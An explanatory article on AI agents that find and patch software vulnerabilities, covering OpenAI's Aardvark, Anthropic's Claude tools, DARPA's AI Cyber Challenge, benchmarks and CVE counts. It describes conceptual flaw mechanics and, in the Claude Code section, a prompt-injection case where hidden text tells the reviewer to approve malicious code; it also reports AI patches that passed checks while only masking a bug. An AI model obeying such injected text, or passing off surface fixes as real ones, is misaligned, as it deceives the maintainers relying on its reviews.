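# OpenAI's Aardvark and the case for AI agents as security researchers

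## Before autumn 2025: how software flaws are found, reported and counted

In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an AI agent for finding security flaws in software. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running tools and code. Aardvark reads a project's source code, looks for vulnerabilities (flaws that someone could use to break the software's security), tests what it finds and proposes fixes. Anthropic, a rival AI company, was training its Claude models for similar work at about the same time. Both companies argue that such tools help defenders more than attackers. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the much older process of finding, reporting and counting flaws, and on the people who do most of that work.

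### From a faulty commit to an installed fix

In an invented example, a volunteer adds a feature to a small open-source library that reads photo files. The feature shows the caption stored inside each photo. The new code sets aside 64 bytes of memory, called a buffer, and copies the caption into it. It reads the caption's length from a number in the file but never checks whether that number is larger than 64. A 500-byte caption therefore overruns the buffer by 436 bytes and overwrites whatever the program kept next to it in memory. Usually the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses those 436 bytes carefully may get it to run the attacker's own instructions on the computer of anyone who opens the photo. The missing check is called a vulnerability, and a photo made to take advantage of it is called an exploit.

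Mistakes of this kind, called memory-safety errors, account for more than 70% of the vulnerabilities reported in the Chrome browser and in the iOS, macOS and Android operating systems, according to *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025).

The flaw enters the library in a single commit, a recorded change to the code. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, tries the feature on a few ordinary photos, sees captions and accepts the commit. After that, no one has to read those lines again. A researcher, a user puzzled by a crash or a criminal might find the flaw in a week or in ten years.

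Suppose a researcher finds the flaw before an attacker does. The researcher writes privately to the maintainer, giving the version number, the steps to reproduce the crash and a sample photo. A public report would reveal the flaw to attackers while every user was still exposed. Telling the maintainer first, and publishing only once there is a fix or a deadline has passed, is called coordinated disclosure. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that helps finders and software makers deal with each other, divides what happens after discovery into five phases: reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

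The maintainer then has to find out whether the report is true and how much it matters, which is called triage. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the open-source security industry foundation OpenSSF, recommends acknowledging a report within a day or two and then classifying it as a vulnerability, an ordinary bug, a feature request, or the software working as intended. Classifying it takes someone who knows the code. A project with one to five maintainers may have no separate security team, so the maintainers have to fit triage around their other work, and it is often slow.

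If the report holds up, the two sides agree how long to keep it secret, and the usual period varies. OpenSSF notes that the mailing list for Linux distributors allows at most 14 days, CERT/CC publishes after 45 days even without a fix, and Google's policy sets 90. Willis (2025), who leads Project Zero, Google's in-house team of vulnerability researchers, explained that the team adds another 30 days for people to adopt the patch if the fix arrives before the deadline. An attacker may find the same flaw during a long period of secrecy, but having no deadline has historically been worse, because many suppliers left the flaw unfixed.

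The one-line patch for the caption flaw refuses any caption over 64 bytes. The maintainer still has to write and test it in private, where few colleagues can review it. OpenSSF warns that a patch written this way may not fix the flaw or may break something else.

The maintainer also asks for a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. The maintainer then publishes the new version and the announcement, ideally on the same day and early in the week. From then on, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. OpenSSF estimates that withholding the technical details delays them by a few days at most.

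Users are still not safe once the library is fixed, because it is built into other products, such as a gallery app or the software of a photo-printing kiosk. The maker of each product must take the new version, test it and ship an update, and then each owner must install it. Willis calls the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap", The Record reported in 2025. It is the time between the original project having a fix and the makers of products built on it passing that fix on.

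Discovery, triage and installation are usually the slow stages of fixing a flaw, and checking a patch often takes longer than writing it. An AI tool that speeds up only discovery sends more reports to the same few maintainers.

### Static analysis and fuzzing

Developers automated part of the search for flaws long before language models could help. Static analysis examines source code without running it, by matching it against rules that describe dangerous patterns. Flawfinder, one of the simpler tools, flags calls to certain risky copying functions. It would catch the caption flaw if the volunteer had used one of those functions, but would miss it if the volunteer had written the copying loop by hand. It would also flag every safe use of the same functions. More elaborate analysers, such as GitHub's CodeQL, track how data moves through the program, but they still fail on large codebases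 with several languages and complicated internal rules.

Fuzzing runs the program instead. A fuzzer feeds it huge numbers of generated or mangled inputs and keeps the ones that cause a crash or some other illegal state. Given a photo with a caption, a fuzzer may eventually stretch the caption past 64 bytes, and the resulting crash is hard to dispute. But a fuzzer can only find flaws in code that its inputs reach. If the photo format includes a checksum, a number that must agree with the rest of the file, the program rejects nearly every mangled photo before the caption code runs. Fuzzing also needs a harness, a small program written for the project to feed it the inputs. And it tends to miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a page that shows one customer another customer's invoices, unless someone builds a special detector for them.

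Two measures describe how well such a tool performs. Recall is the share of the real flaws present that the tool finds. Precision is the share of its reports that identify real flaws. Suppose the photo library contains 10 real flaws and a tool files 40 reports, 8 of which each identify a different real flaw. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 40, or 20%. The other 32 reports are false positives, which somebody has to read to rule out. A more selective tool that reports only two flaws, both real, has 100% precision but 20% recall.

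A maintainer can work out precision by going through the reports. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so researchers use programs with known flaws. Hassler and colleagues used 112 publicly known flaws, which the makers of a test set had put back into seven open-source programs. They ran 13 fuzzers, with ten 48-hour trials each, and five static analysers. Only the fuzzers found 33 of the flaws, only the analysers found 30, both groups found 10, and neither found the other 39. The best fuzzer, AFL++, found 37, and the best analyser, CodeQL, found 31. The two methods look about equally effective, though they mostly found different flaws.

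The result is less of a draw on closer inspection. The automatic scoring gave an analyser credit for reporting roughly the right type of flaw in the right function. Two of the researchers also read the reports for the affected functions and judged whether a reviewer could have identified the actual flaw from them. By that standard, CodeQL's count fell from 31 to 8, which cut its recall from 28% to 7%, and the total for all five analysers fell to 12.

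Precision was poor too. The five analysers produced about 44,000 reports, and only 0.24% of CodeQL's matched a known flaw. Its true precision may be higher, since these programs probably contain real flaws that nobody has catalogued, but checking would be slow. Each researcher needed about twenty hours to review 424 reports. At that pace, one person would need roughly a year of full-time work to read all 44,000. The team had switched on every security-related rule, and a project that tuned its tools would see fewer reports, perhaps with lower recall.

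*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a broader survey, covering 246 static security analysers. Only 11.8% of them were claimed to have detected even one vulnerability that an attacker could exploit.

### What a CVE number counts

A count of CVE numbers makes a bad score, though companies and researchers like to cite it because the numbers are public and easy to add up. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) allow software makers, open-source projects, research groups and others that the programme has authorised to assign the numbers. Each number covers one flaw that can be fixed independently of other flaws, and products that contain the same vulnerable code share a number. The caption flaw therefore counts once, whether the library runs in a single hobby project or on a billion phones.

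A flaw can also receive a number without anyone becoming safer. The rules call for assigning one whether or not a fix exists, and an organisation that cannot decide whether something qualifies "SHOULD err on the side of assignment". A record must identify an affected product and a type of flaw, but it need not include a severity score. If a company catches the caption flaw in its own product before the first release, the flaw should get no number, even though catching it protects every future customer.

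A project's rules for assigning CVE numbers can greatly affect the total. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, assign numbers to any bug fix they identify as a potential security issue, because almost any kernel bug might be exploitable. They do this automatically only after a fix is available. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page warns users that many of these entries will be irrelevant to their systems, since any one machine uses only a small part of the code. Fifty kernel CVEs are therefore not comparable with fifty in a web browser. Assessing a batch of CVEs requires knowing how serious each flaw was, how many people ran the affected code and how many of them have installed the fix.

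### Summer 2025: a competition and a complaint

The largest public test of language models at finding and patching software flaws, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it for two years, and teams built systems to do this work without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source projects written in C and Java. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code, most of them newly written so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training.

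Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real, unplanted flaws, and the teams supplied 11 patches for such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

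These are combined totals, so no single system should get credit for 86%. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group of competitors and organisers, later also examined in *SoK* how much of the result needed AI. In their own laboratory runs, ordinary fuzzing with no language model found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, with 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit most of that gain to the language models. The models were especially useful when they had a recent code change to examine, or when an input had to meet an awkward condition, such as being correctly compressed, to reach the flaw. Zhang and colleagues also raised the count of unplanted flaws to 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

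AI systems were worse at patching flaws than at finding them. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains that patching is harder because a patch has to remove the vulnerability without changing what the program is meant to do, which the model often has to infer from the code. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. Expert reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected patches limited how many times an endless loop could repeat without fixing the cause, and one stopped a crash in an image library but left wrong colours along the edges. Two of the more accurate finalists still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

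The contest also had only a light penalty for bad submissions. A system that was wrong half the time on a task lost only about 6% of its points there. Bad reports are a much heavier burden on maintainers, as Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, complained in July 2025 in *Death by a thousand slops*. Curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, and the project paid bounties to people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025) wrote that about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports generated with a chatbot, and that only about 5% of submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, and some of them had perhaps three hours a week for curl altogether.

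Those figures imply that each report took 1.5 to 12 hours of labour. With one report in twenty genuine, the team was spending 30 to 240 hours for each real flaw, though the upper figure would be right only if every report took as long as the worst ones. AI was only part of the problem. About three-quarters of submissions were neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities. Stenberg also complained of bad reports from humans, though he suspected that AI was behind many of those.

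Before the flood of AI reports, the bounty had worked well, bringing in 81 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019 for a little over $90,000. Stenberg wondered whether the money now attracted people who pasted code into a chatbot hoping for a payout, but worried that dropping it would drive away skilled researchers too. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, some months before the quality of AI reports changed. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a commercial platform for such programmes, to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake, and from 1 March the project took reports on HackerOne again, without the rewards.

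## August to October 2025: OpenAI announces Aardvark and Anthropic trains Claude for defence

OpenAI announced Aardvark on 30 October 2025. The agent ran on GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, and at first only a small group of partners could use it. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* called the approach "defender-first". The agent would watch a project's code as developers changed it, so that they could fix flaws before attackers noticed them. OpenAI's *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form* required partners to keep their code on GitHub's cloud service, and OpenAI promised not to train its models on that code. The company renamed the agent Codex Security in March 2026, and the documentation under that name explains several steps more fully than the launch post did.

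### Aardvark's four stages

Aardvark first reads the whole repository, which holds a project's code and its history. It then writes a threat model, a description of what the program must protect, what it trusts and where someone could attack it. In the photo library from the earlier example, the unchecked caption is dangerous because the photo may come from a stranger. If the same code copied text from a file that only the developers could edit, an attacker could not exploit it. When the threat model lists photos as untrusted input, the agent focuses on the caption code and doesn't send the maintainer a report about the developers' file.

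The agent drafts this description from the code, which often doesn't show how an organisation runs the program. For example, a service written for an office network may now be exposed to the open internet. Users can therefore edit the threat model, and OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends doing so first if findings miss the areas they care about or appear in unexpected places.

The second stage is scanning commits. Aardvark checks each new commit against the threat model and the whole repository, because a change that looks harmless can be dangerous in combination with code elsewhere. When a customer first connects a repository, Aardvark also scans the project's history.

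OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives an example, using "SAST" to refer to static analysis. A website receives a web address, checks it against a list of permitted patterns, decodes any special characters and then redirects the visitor to it. A static analyser can detect the check, but the check is done on the encoded text, and the decoded address may lead somewhere else. Express, a popular framework for building websites, had a flaw of this sort in 2024.

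To find the flaw, the model has to work out what the developer wanted the check to guarantee. If it gets that wrong, it can miss a real flaw or report safe code as flawed. OpenAI also chose not to start the agent with a static analyser's report, because the agent might then concentrate on places where the analyser had already looked. That seems reasonable, but the agent can then miss something a simple rule would have caught. OpenAI still regards static analysis as a useful extra layer.

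In the third stage, validation, Aardvark tries to trigger the suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code without endangering anything else. For the caption flaw, it would make a photo with an overlong caption and check whether the library crashed. This is meant to remove false positives before a person has to read them. OpenAI later said that the agent sometimes extracts a small piece of the program and writes a miniature fuzzer for it, and that it can also use a constraint solver, a program that works out whether any input could satisfy a set of conditions. In its launch post, OpenAI said that Aardvark "does not rely on" fuzzing, but at least the later version uses it as one of its tools.

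OpenAI promises this test only "when possible". Many programs won't run without a particular database, device or network, and OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes deeper validation for customers who set up an environment tailored to their project. A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because there may be no flaw or the agent may not have found the right input. Dropping all such findings would lower recall, and reporting them would leave maintainers with unconfirmed findings. Even a crash can mislead, because an agent testing one function on its own may crash it with an input that the rest of the program would have rejected.

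Finally, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes a patch. Aardvark scans the patch and attaches it to the finding, and a person decides whether to accept it. The patch may still stop the crash without removing the cause, or break something that used to work, as some of Claude Code's patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws did. Aardvark's scan offers some protection, but both agents rely on OpenAI's models and could miss the same problems. OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* tells customers to put these patches through their normal review.

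### The launch figures

At launch, OpenAI reported that Aardvark had identified 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in what it called "golden" repositories. OpenAI also said that Aardvark's discoveries in open-source projects had received ten CVE numbers, and that in the company's testing, about 1.2% of commits introduced bugs.

The 92% figure measures recall, but a maintainer also needs to know how many of the tool's reports are false positives. SC Media's *New OpenAI Aardvark agent automates vulnerability management* reported it as "accuracy", a serious mistake, since a tool that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall. OpenAI promised few false positives but didn't publish a rate.

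OpenAI also didn't publish the make-up of the test set, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI releases ‘Aardvark’ security and patching model* described the repositories as "unspecified". The number of flaws matters because 92% could mean 23 out of 25 or 920 out of 1,000. Their origin matters too, because GPT-5 may have seen known flaws and their fixes in its training data, and planted flaws can be more obvious than natural ones. For the ten CVEs, OpenAI did not say how many projects it had scanned or how many of its reports maintainers had turned down.

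These figures are not enough to calculate Aardvark's precision, but they show that even a small error rate would give reviewers many false reports to read, because clean commits far outnumber faulty ones. At OpenAI's rate, 120 of every 10,000 commits introduce a bug, and a tool with 92% recall would catch about 110 of them. If the tool also wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,880 clean commits, it would produce about 99 false reports, and its precision would be 110 out of 209, or about 53%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, it would produce 494 false reports, and precision would fall to about 18%. For nine in ten reports to be right, it could flag only about one clean commit in 800.

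This calculation favours the tool because the 1.2% covers bugs of all kinds, many of which have nothing to do with security. If only one in ten of those faulty commits contained a vulnerability, the tool would catch 11 vulnerabilities among the same 10,000 commits, and a 1% error rate would bring precision down to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the 92%, which comes from a test on selected repositories, carries over to ordinary commits, and it may not. The sandbox could keep the error rate well below 1%, but in October 2025 outsiders had no figure to check.

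### Claude Code's security review

On 6 August, Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025) had introduced a simpler tool, a command that developers could type to have Claude look for vulnerabilities in their code before they committed it. A companion program for GitHub automatically checked every pull request, a proposed change awaiting approval, and left comments beside the suspicious lines. Developers could then ask Claude to fix what it had found.

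Anthropic reported that the tool had already caught two flaws in the company's own code. One was in an internal program that ran a web server meant only for connections from the same computer. A malicious website could have got around that restriction and run its own commands on the machine. The other was in a system for managing passwords and keys, which an attacker could have tricked into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. Developers fixed both flaws before the code shipped. A fuzzer looking for crashes would probably miss flaws like these, but two successes don't show how often the tool was wrong.

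Anthropic's published instructions, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, show how the company tried to limit false alarms. For a pull request, Claude analyses only the files that changed. A filter then discards categories of finding that tend to be minor or wrong, including attacks that only overload a program and "open redirects", in which a site sends visitors to an address the attacker chose. The Express flaw that OpenAI used as its example was an open redirect, so Anthropic's tool would have discarded it by default. Projects can loosen the filter if they accept more false alarms. The workflow also had no equivalent of Aardvark's sandbox, where the agent runs the code to confirm a suspected flaw.

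Anthropic warned that the GitHub tool was not hardened against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the material it reads. A stranger could submit malicious code along with text telling Claude to approve it. Anthropic therefore advised using the tool only on trusted pull requests and having a maintainer review outside contributions first. This made the tool less useful to open-source projects, whose maintainers would most like help with changes from strangers.

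### Training Claude to find and fix flaws

In 2025, Anthropic also entered Claude in hacking competitions designed for people. Claude often placed in the top 25%, though it fell behind the best teams on the hardest challenges. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) concluded from these results that AI could make it easier for attackers to automate the use of basic vulnerabilities, so defenders needed better tools too.

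Claude had picked up these skills as a by-product of general training. A small team at Anthropic set out to improve some of them for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The team worked on finding vulnerabilities, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. It deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. "We should not cede the cyber advantage derived from AI to attackers and criminals," the company wrote in its 3 October post on the work, *Building AI for cyber defenders*.

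This line is hard to draw cleanly, because an agent that finds a flaw and writes an input to trigger it has also done part of an attacker's job. CyberScoop's *Anthropic touts safety, security improvements in Claude Sonnet 4.5* reported that Anthropic acknowledged the skills were "dual-use". OpenAI made the same admission in December in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), while stating that its goal was to bring "significant advantages for defenders". Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on much more than the choice of training tasks.

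The first test that Anthropic reported, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), measures skill at attacking. It uses 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, where teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. In one task, the files for a login page reveal a username and password, and a programming error lets an attacker skip the one-time code. The agent has to notice both mistakes, use them to log in and submit the flag. It scores one point for the right flag and nothing otherwise. The fastest human teams had needed from two minutes to almost 25 hours per task. In 2024 the best models, working without hints, solved only tasks that had taken those teams 11 minutes or less.

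Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the tasks when given ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9%. Anthropic used 37 of the 40 tasks because the other three were difficult to run. One task involved extracting malware from recorded network traffic and decrypting it. Claude took 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would have needed at least an hour.

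Ten attempts are a fair allowance for an attacker, who only has to get in once and whose success is confirmed by a flag. They help a code reviewer less, because nothing confirms which of ten conflicting opinions on a commit's safety is right. Every Cybench task also contains a flaw, so the test cannot measure how often a model reports flaws in safe code.

The second test, CyberGym, is closer to a maintainer's work. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws from 188 real projects, all since fixed. The agent gets the old code and a description of the flaw, typically several hundred thousand lines and about 24 words respectively. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. In one successful run, the description named a function in an image program that mishandled a block of data shorter than five bytes. The agent located the function, found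 a sample image among the project's test files and made a malformed version. That version didn't cause a crash, so the agent added one more byte, which did.

Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9% of these flaws with a spending limit of $2 each. With thirty attempts per flaw, at a total cost of about $45, it succeeded on 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 66.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* (April 2026). Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) put results for the year at over 85%, compared with under 20% at the beginning of 2025. With scores on the original test nearing the maximum, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduced a fuller test of 920 flaws, which agents have to find, trigger and patch.

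CyberGym's main test gives the agent a description of each flaw that tells it roughly where to look, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that a model finds 85% of the flaws in a program. Without the description, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, triggered only 3.5% of the target flaws. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, so a fuzzer had already found them all. They are also all of a kind that crashes programs written in C or C++, so the test doesn't cover problems such as flawed password checks or leaked invoices.

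Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, the model behind Aardvark, on a sample of 300 flaws, and it succeeded on 22.0%. That figure isn't directly comparable with Aardvark's 92%, because CyberGym required a working trigger, whereas OpenAI counted flaws that Aardvark had "identified" and did not say whether Aardvark also had to trigger them. OpenAI had also built a specialised agent around the model, with an undisclosed budget.

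Searching for unknown flaws is the more realistic task. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the current code of 431 projects with no description of what to look for. It produced 56 crashes, which the researchers had to sort through by hand, and they confirmed 22 separate new vulnerabilities. Some of the other crashes may have been duplicates rather than false alarms, since one flaw can cause several crashes.

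Anthropic ran the same kind of search with Sonnet 4.5. With one attempt per project, the model found new flaws in 5% of projects, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. With thirty attempts, it found them in over 33%. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success in every project, thirty attempts would have found a flaw in about 79% of them. The lower figure suggests that Claude was fairly likely to succeed in some projects and found nothing in many others, however often it tried.

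Patching was the weakest part of the results. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a description of each CyberGym flaw and information about the crash, and asked it for a fix. Claude then compared each patch with the human developers' fix and judged 15% of them to be equivalent. The true share of good patches could be higher, because a flaw often has more than one correct fix and this method would mark down a valid alternative. It could also be lower if Claude missed the same mistakes when judging the patches that it had made when writing them. Anthropic's staff checked a sample of the highest-scoring patches by hand and found that they did the same thing as the human fixes. This is reassuring about the best patches, but the check didn't cover the rest of the 15% or show how many good patches Claude had rejected.

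Human patches are also an imperfect standard. Some inputs that agents wrote for Wang and colleagues crashed even the patched versions, which led the researchers to 18 cases where the developers' original patch was incomplete.

Google was developing agents both to find vulnerabilities and to fix them. *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Agent That Finds and Fixes Code Vulnerabilities* (McDade, 2025) reports that its Big Sleep agent had found a critical vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, before attackers could exploit it. On 6 October, *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presented a second agent, which repairs code. Unlike Aardvark, CodeMender openly relies on static analysis and fuzzing, along with a debugger and a separate model that compares the code before and after each change. In one case, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but CodeMender traced the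 cause to a mistake in how the program kept track of nested elements in a file. It can also rewrite old code to make a class of memory errors harmless. In six months, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes. This is stronger evidence than a score on a private test set, because the code had to satisfy someone outside Google. However, Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, and Popa and Flynn did not say how many patches they or the maintainers had rejected.

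## February to August 2026: the tools reach customers and OpenAI lists its CVEs

On 6 March 2026, OpenAI renamed Aardvark to Codex Security and opened it to ChatGPT Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, free for the first month. The Hacker News noted that Anthropic had launched a rival scanner, Claude Code Security, a few weeks earlier.

The agent still worked much as Aardvark had, but customers could now give it more information about their systems. Besides editing the threat model, they could set up an environment where their program was running. The agent could then attack the live system and write a working exploit as evidence. For the photo library, it might upload a photo with an overlong caption to a gallery website that uses the library and check whether the site rejects the file before the faulty code runs.

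When a user changes the severity of a finding, the agent can also revise the threat model and apply the change to later scans. This should spare a team from dismissing the same harmless finding every week, but a mistaken correction may carry over too. If a developer lowers the severity of the caption flaw because they wrongly believe that only staff can upload photos, the agent may underrate similar flaws elsewhere.

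### 11,353 serious findings

OpenAI reported that the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside testers' repositories in the 30 days before the launch. It produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, or about one serious finding for every 106 commits. OpenAI said critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits and took this as a sign that the tool kept noise low. But a low rate of findings doesn't show that the findings are correct, and OpenAI didn't say how many of the 11,353 findings its customers had confirmed or fixed.

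The total looks high beside OpenAI's October figure, which was that about 1.2% of commits introduced bugs of any kind. Serious security findings alone now amounted to about 0.95% of commits. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different code, one commit can produce several findings, and a first scan of a project's history can turn up flaws that are years old. Still, if both figures held for the same code, nearly four in five faulty commits would contain a serious vulnerability, which is hard to believe. The mismatch doesn't prove that many findings were false, but it is a good reason to want a count of the confirmed ones.

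Curl's security team spent at least 1.5 hours of labour on each report in 2025. At that pace, checking all 11,353 findings would take about 17,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 100 people. Evidence from the sandbox should make each check quicker, and an unknown number of customers shared the work.

OpenAI also reported that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories during the test period, that findings with exaggerated severity had fallen by more than 90%, and that noise in one case had fallen by 84%. It gave no starting level for any of these reductions. Halving the share of false reports could take it from 80% to 40%, which would still waste much of a maintainer's time, or from 10% to 5%, which would be excellent. OpenAI also didn't define "noise", and it chose which case to mention for the 84% figure.

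A tool can also cut its false positives by reporting fewer findings and missing more real flaws. OpenAI published no new recall figure to rule that out.

### Sixteen CVE numbers

The launch post gave more detail about flaws in open-source software. OpenAI wrote that "Fourteen CVEs have been assigned with dual reporting on two", and an appendix gave examples with their CVE numbers, which outsiders can check. The appendix contains sixteen numbers, perhaps because OpenAI meant fourteen of its own plus two that someone else had also reported.

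AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, is the other finder in several of these cases. The table lists the severity assigned by the project or a public vulnerability database, the finder credited in public advisories and records, and the date the flaw or its fix became public.

| Project | Flaw | Severity | Credited finder | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS | CVE-2025-32988, memory freed twice | Low | OpenAI | July 2025 |
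| GnuTLS | CVE-2025-32989, read past a buffer | Medium | OpenAI, "spotted by oss-fuzz" | July 2025 |
| GnuTLS | CVE-2025-32990, write past a buffer | Low | David Aitel | July 2025 |
| Thorium | CVE-2025-35430 to 35436, seven separate flaws | Medium (4.2 to 5.4 out of 10) | OpenAI | September 2025 |
| OpenSSL | CVE-2025-15467, write past a buffer | High | AISLE | January 2026 |
| OpenSSL | CVE-2025-11187, write past a buffer | Moderate | AISLE; Hamza (Metadust) | January 2026 |
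| GnuPG | CVE-2026-24881, write past a buffer | High | OpenAI; AISLE also reported it | January 2026 |
| GnuPG | CVE-2026-24882, write past a buffer | High | OpenAI | January 2026 |
| Gogs | CVE-2025-64175, login bypass | High | OpenAI | February 2026 |
| Gogs | CVE-2026-25242, uploads without login | Moderate | OpenAI | February 2026 |

All sixteen are real flaws. OpenAI labeled the list "high impact", but the table rates only four of them high, and AISLE has the official credit for one of those. The post also mentioned "critical vulnerabilities" in these and other projects, including OpenSSH, PHP and Chromium, but the appendix gives no CVE numbers for them. The listed flaw closest to critical is the Gogs upload problem. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25242* lists its score as 9.8 out of 10 under one version of the standard scoring system and 6.9, or medium, under the next.

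Seven of the CVEs are in Thorium, a malware analysis framework from CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. CISA (2025) described one flaw that let an attacker send a user endless verification emails, and another that crashed the service when someone asked it to split data into zero parts. The flaws were worth fixing, but Thorium is a specialised program, and several of the attacks required an existing account.

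In October 2025, OpenAI had claimed ten CVE numbers without naming them. Exactly ten of the sixteen on the list were public by then, three in GnuTLS and seven in Thorium, so those are probably the ones it meant. If so, none was rated above medium. The CVE number in GitHub's *Gogs Vulnerable to 2FA Bypass via Recovery Code* (2026) was reserved on 28 October, two days before the Aardvark announcement, so OpenAI could have counted that flaw in place of one of the ten.

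It is also unclear how much of the work the agent did. GnuTLS released its fixes in July 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, the model behind Aardvark. OpenAI may have used an early version, but it told the maintainers only that the findings came from its "internal research process". The release announcement, reproduced in *gnutls 3.8.10 fixes 4 CVEs* (Coopersmith, 2025), credits David Aitel for the third GnuTLS flaw and gives no employer.

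The Gogs login flaw is the best example of what a model can add. Gogs is a program for running a private code-hosting site. Users who turn on two-factor login receive recovery codes in case they lose their phone. When someone entered a code, Gogs checked that it existed and was unused, but not that it belonged to the person logging in. An attacker who knew a victim's password could therefore open an account, generate a recovery code and use it to log in as the victim.

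Developers introduced the mistake in April 2017. Exploiting it doesn't cause a crash, so an ordinary fuzzer would have had little chance of finding it. OpenAI's report, reproduced in GitHub's advisory, attributes the discovery to GPT-5 and describes a successful test on a running copy. OpenAI sent the report on 6 August 2025, and the advisory came out on 6 February 2026.

### Two finders for the same flaw

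OpenAI didn't say which two CVEs had "dual reporting". They are probably the two in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE with both, along with a researcher called Hamza for the moderate-severity one, and doesn't name OpenAI. According to Mraz's *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (2026), AISLE reported the high-severity flaw on 14 December 2025. The error closely resembles the caption flaw. OpenSSL copied a value from an encrypted message into a fixed-size buffer without first checking the value's length or verifying that the message was authentic.

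OpenAI may well have found both flaws independently, but the dates of its reports aren't public. AISLE's record is clearer. Its *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* credits the company with all twelve flaws in OpenSSL's January release, and OpenSSL's chief technology officer confirmed that AISLE had disclosed them. Ten of the twelve were low severity. AISLE said it didn't know how many flaws remained, so its recall can't be calculated.

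The high-severity flaw was broader than the first advisory suggested. On 10 February, two weeks after the fix, Jan Lübbe at Pengutronix reported that a second type of message could also trigger it.

A bug in GnuPG, a program for encrypting and signing data, is firmer evidence that two AI systems can find the same flaw. GnuPG set aside 256 bytes for a key arriving in an encrypted email but took the key's length from the email. Genuine keys of this kind are at most 32 bytes long. OpenAI's test message, which had a 400-byte wrapped key, reliably crashed the program, and a malicious sender might have been able to run code. OpenAI reported the bug on 18 January. Two days later, the maintainer found a message from AISLE about the same bug in a spam folder, as GnuPG's *gpg-agent stack buffer overflow in pkdecrypt using KEM* (2026) records. The message had a 10-megabyte attachment, which may be why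 the filter caught it.

The fix rejects any key too large for the buffer. It reached users on 27 January, nine days after OpenAI's report.

OpenSSH is the standard tool for logging in to remote computers. In the notes for version 10.5, its developers also reported several cases where a second researcher independently found a security bug that AI tools had already identified. They concluded that attackers could probably find such bugs too, and began releasing fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version. Rediscovery makes a slow response riskier, and it means a company can't protect users for long just by keeping its own findings secret.

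### One GnuTLS flaw in full

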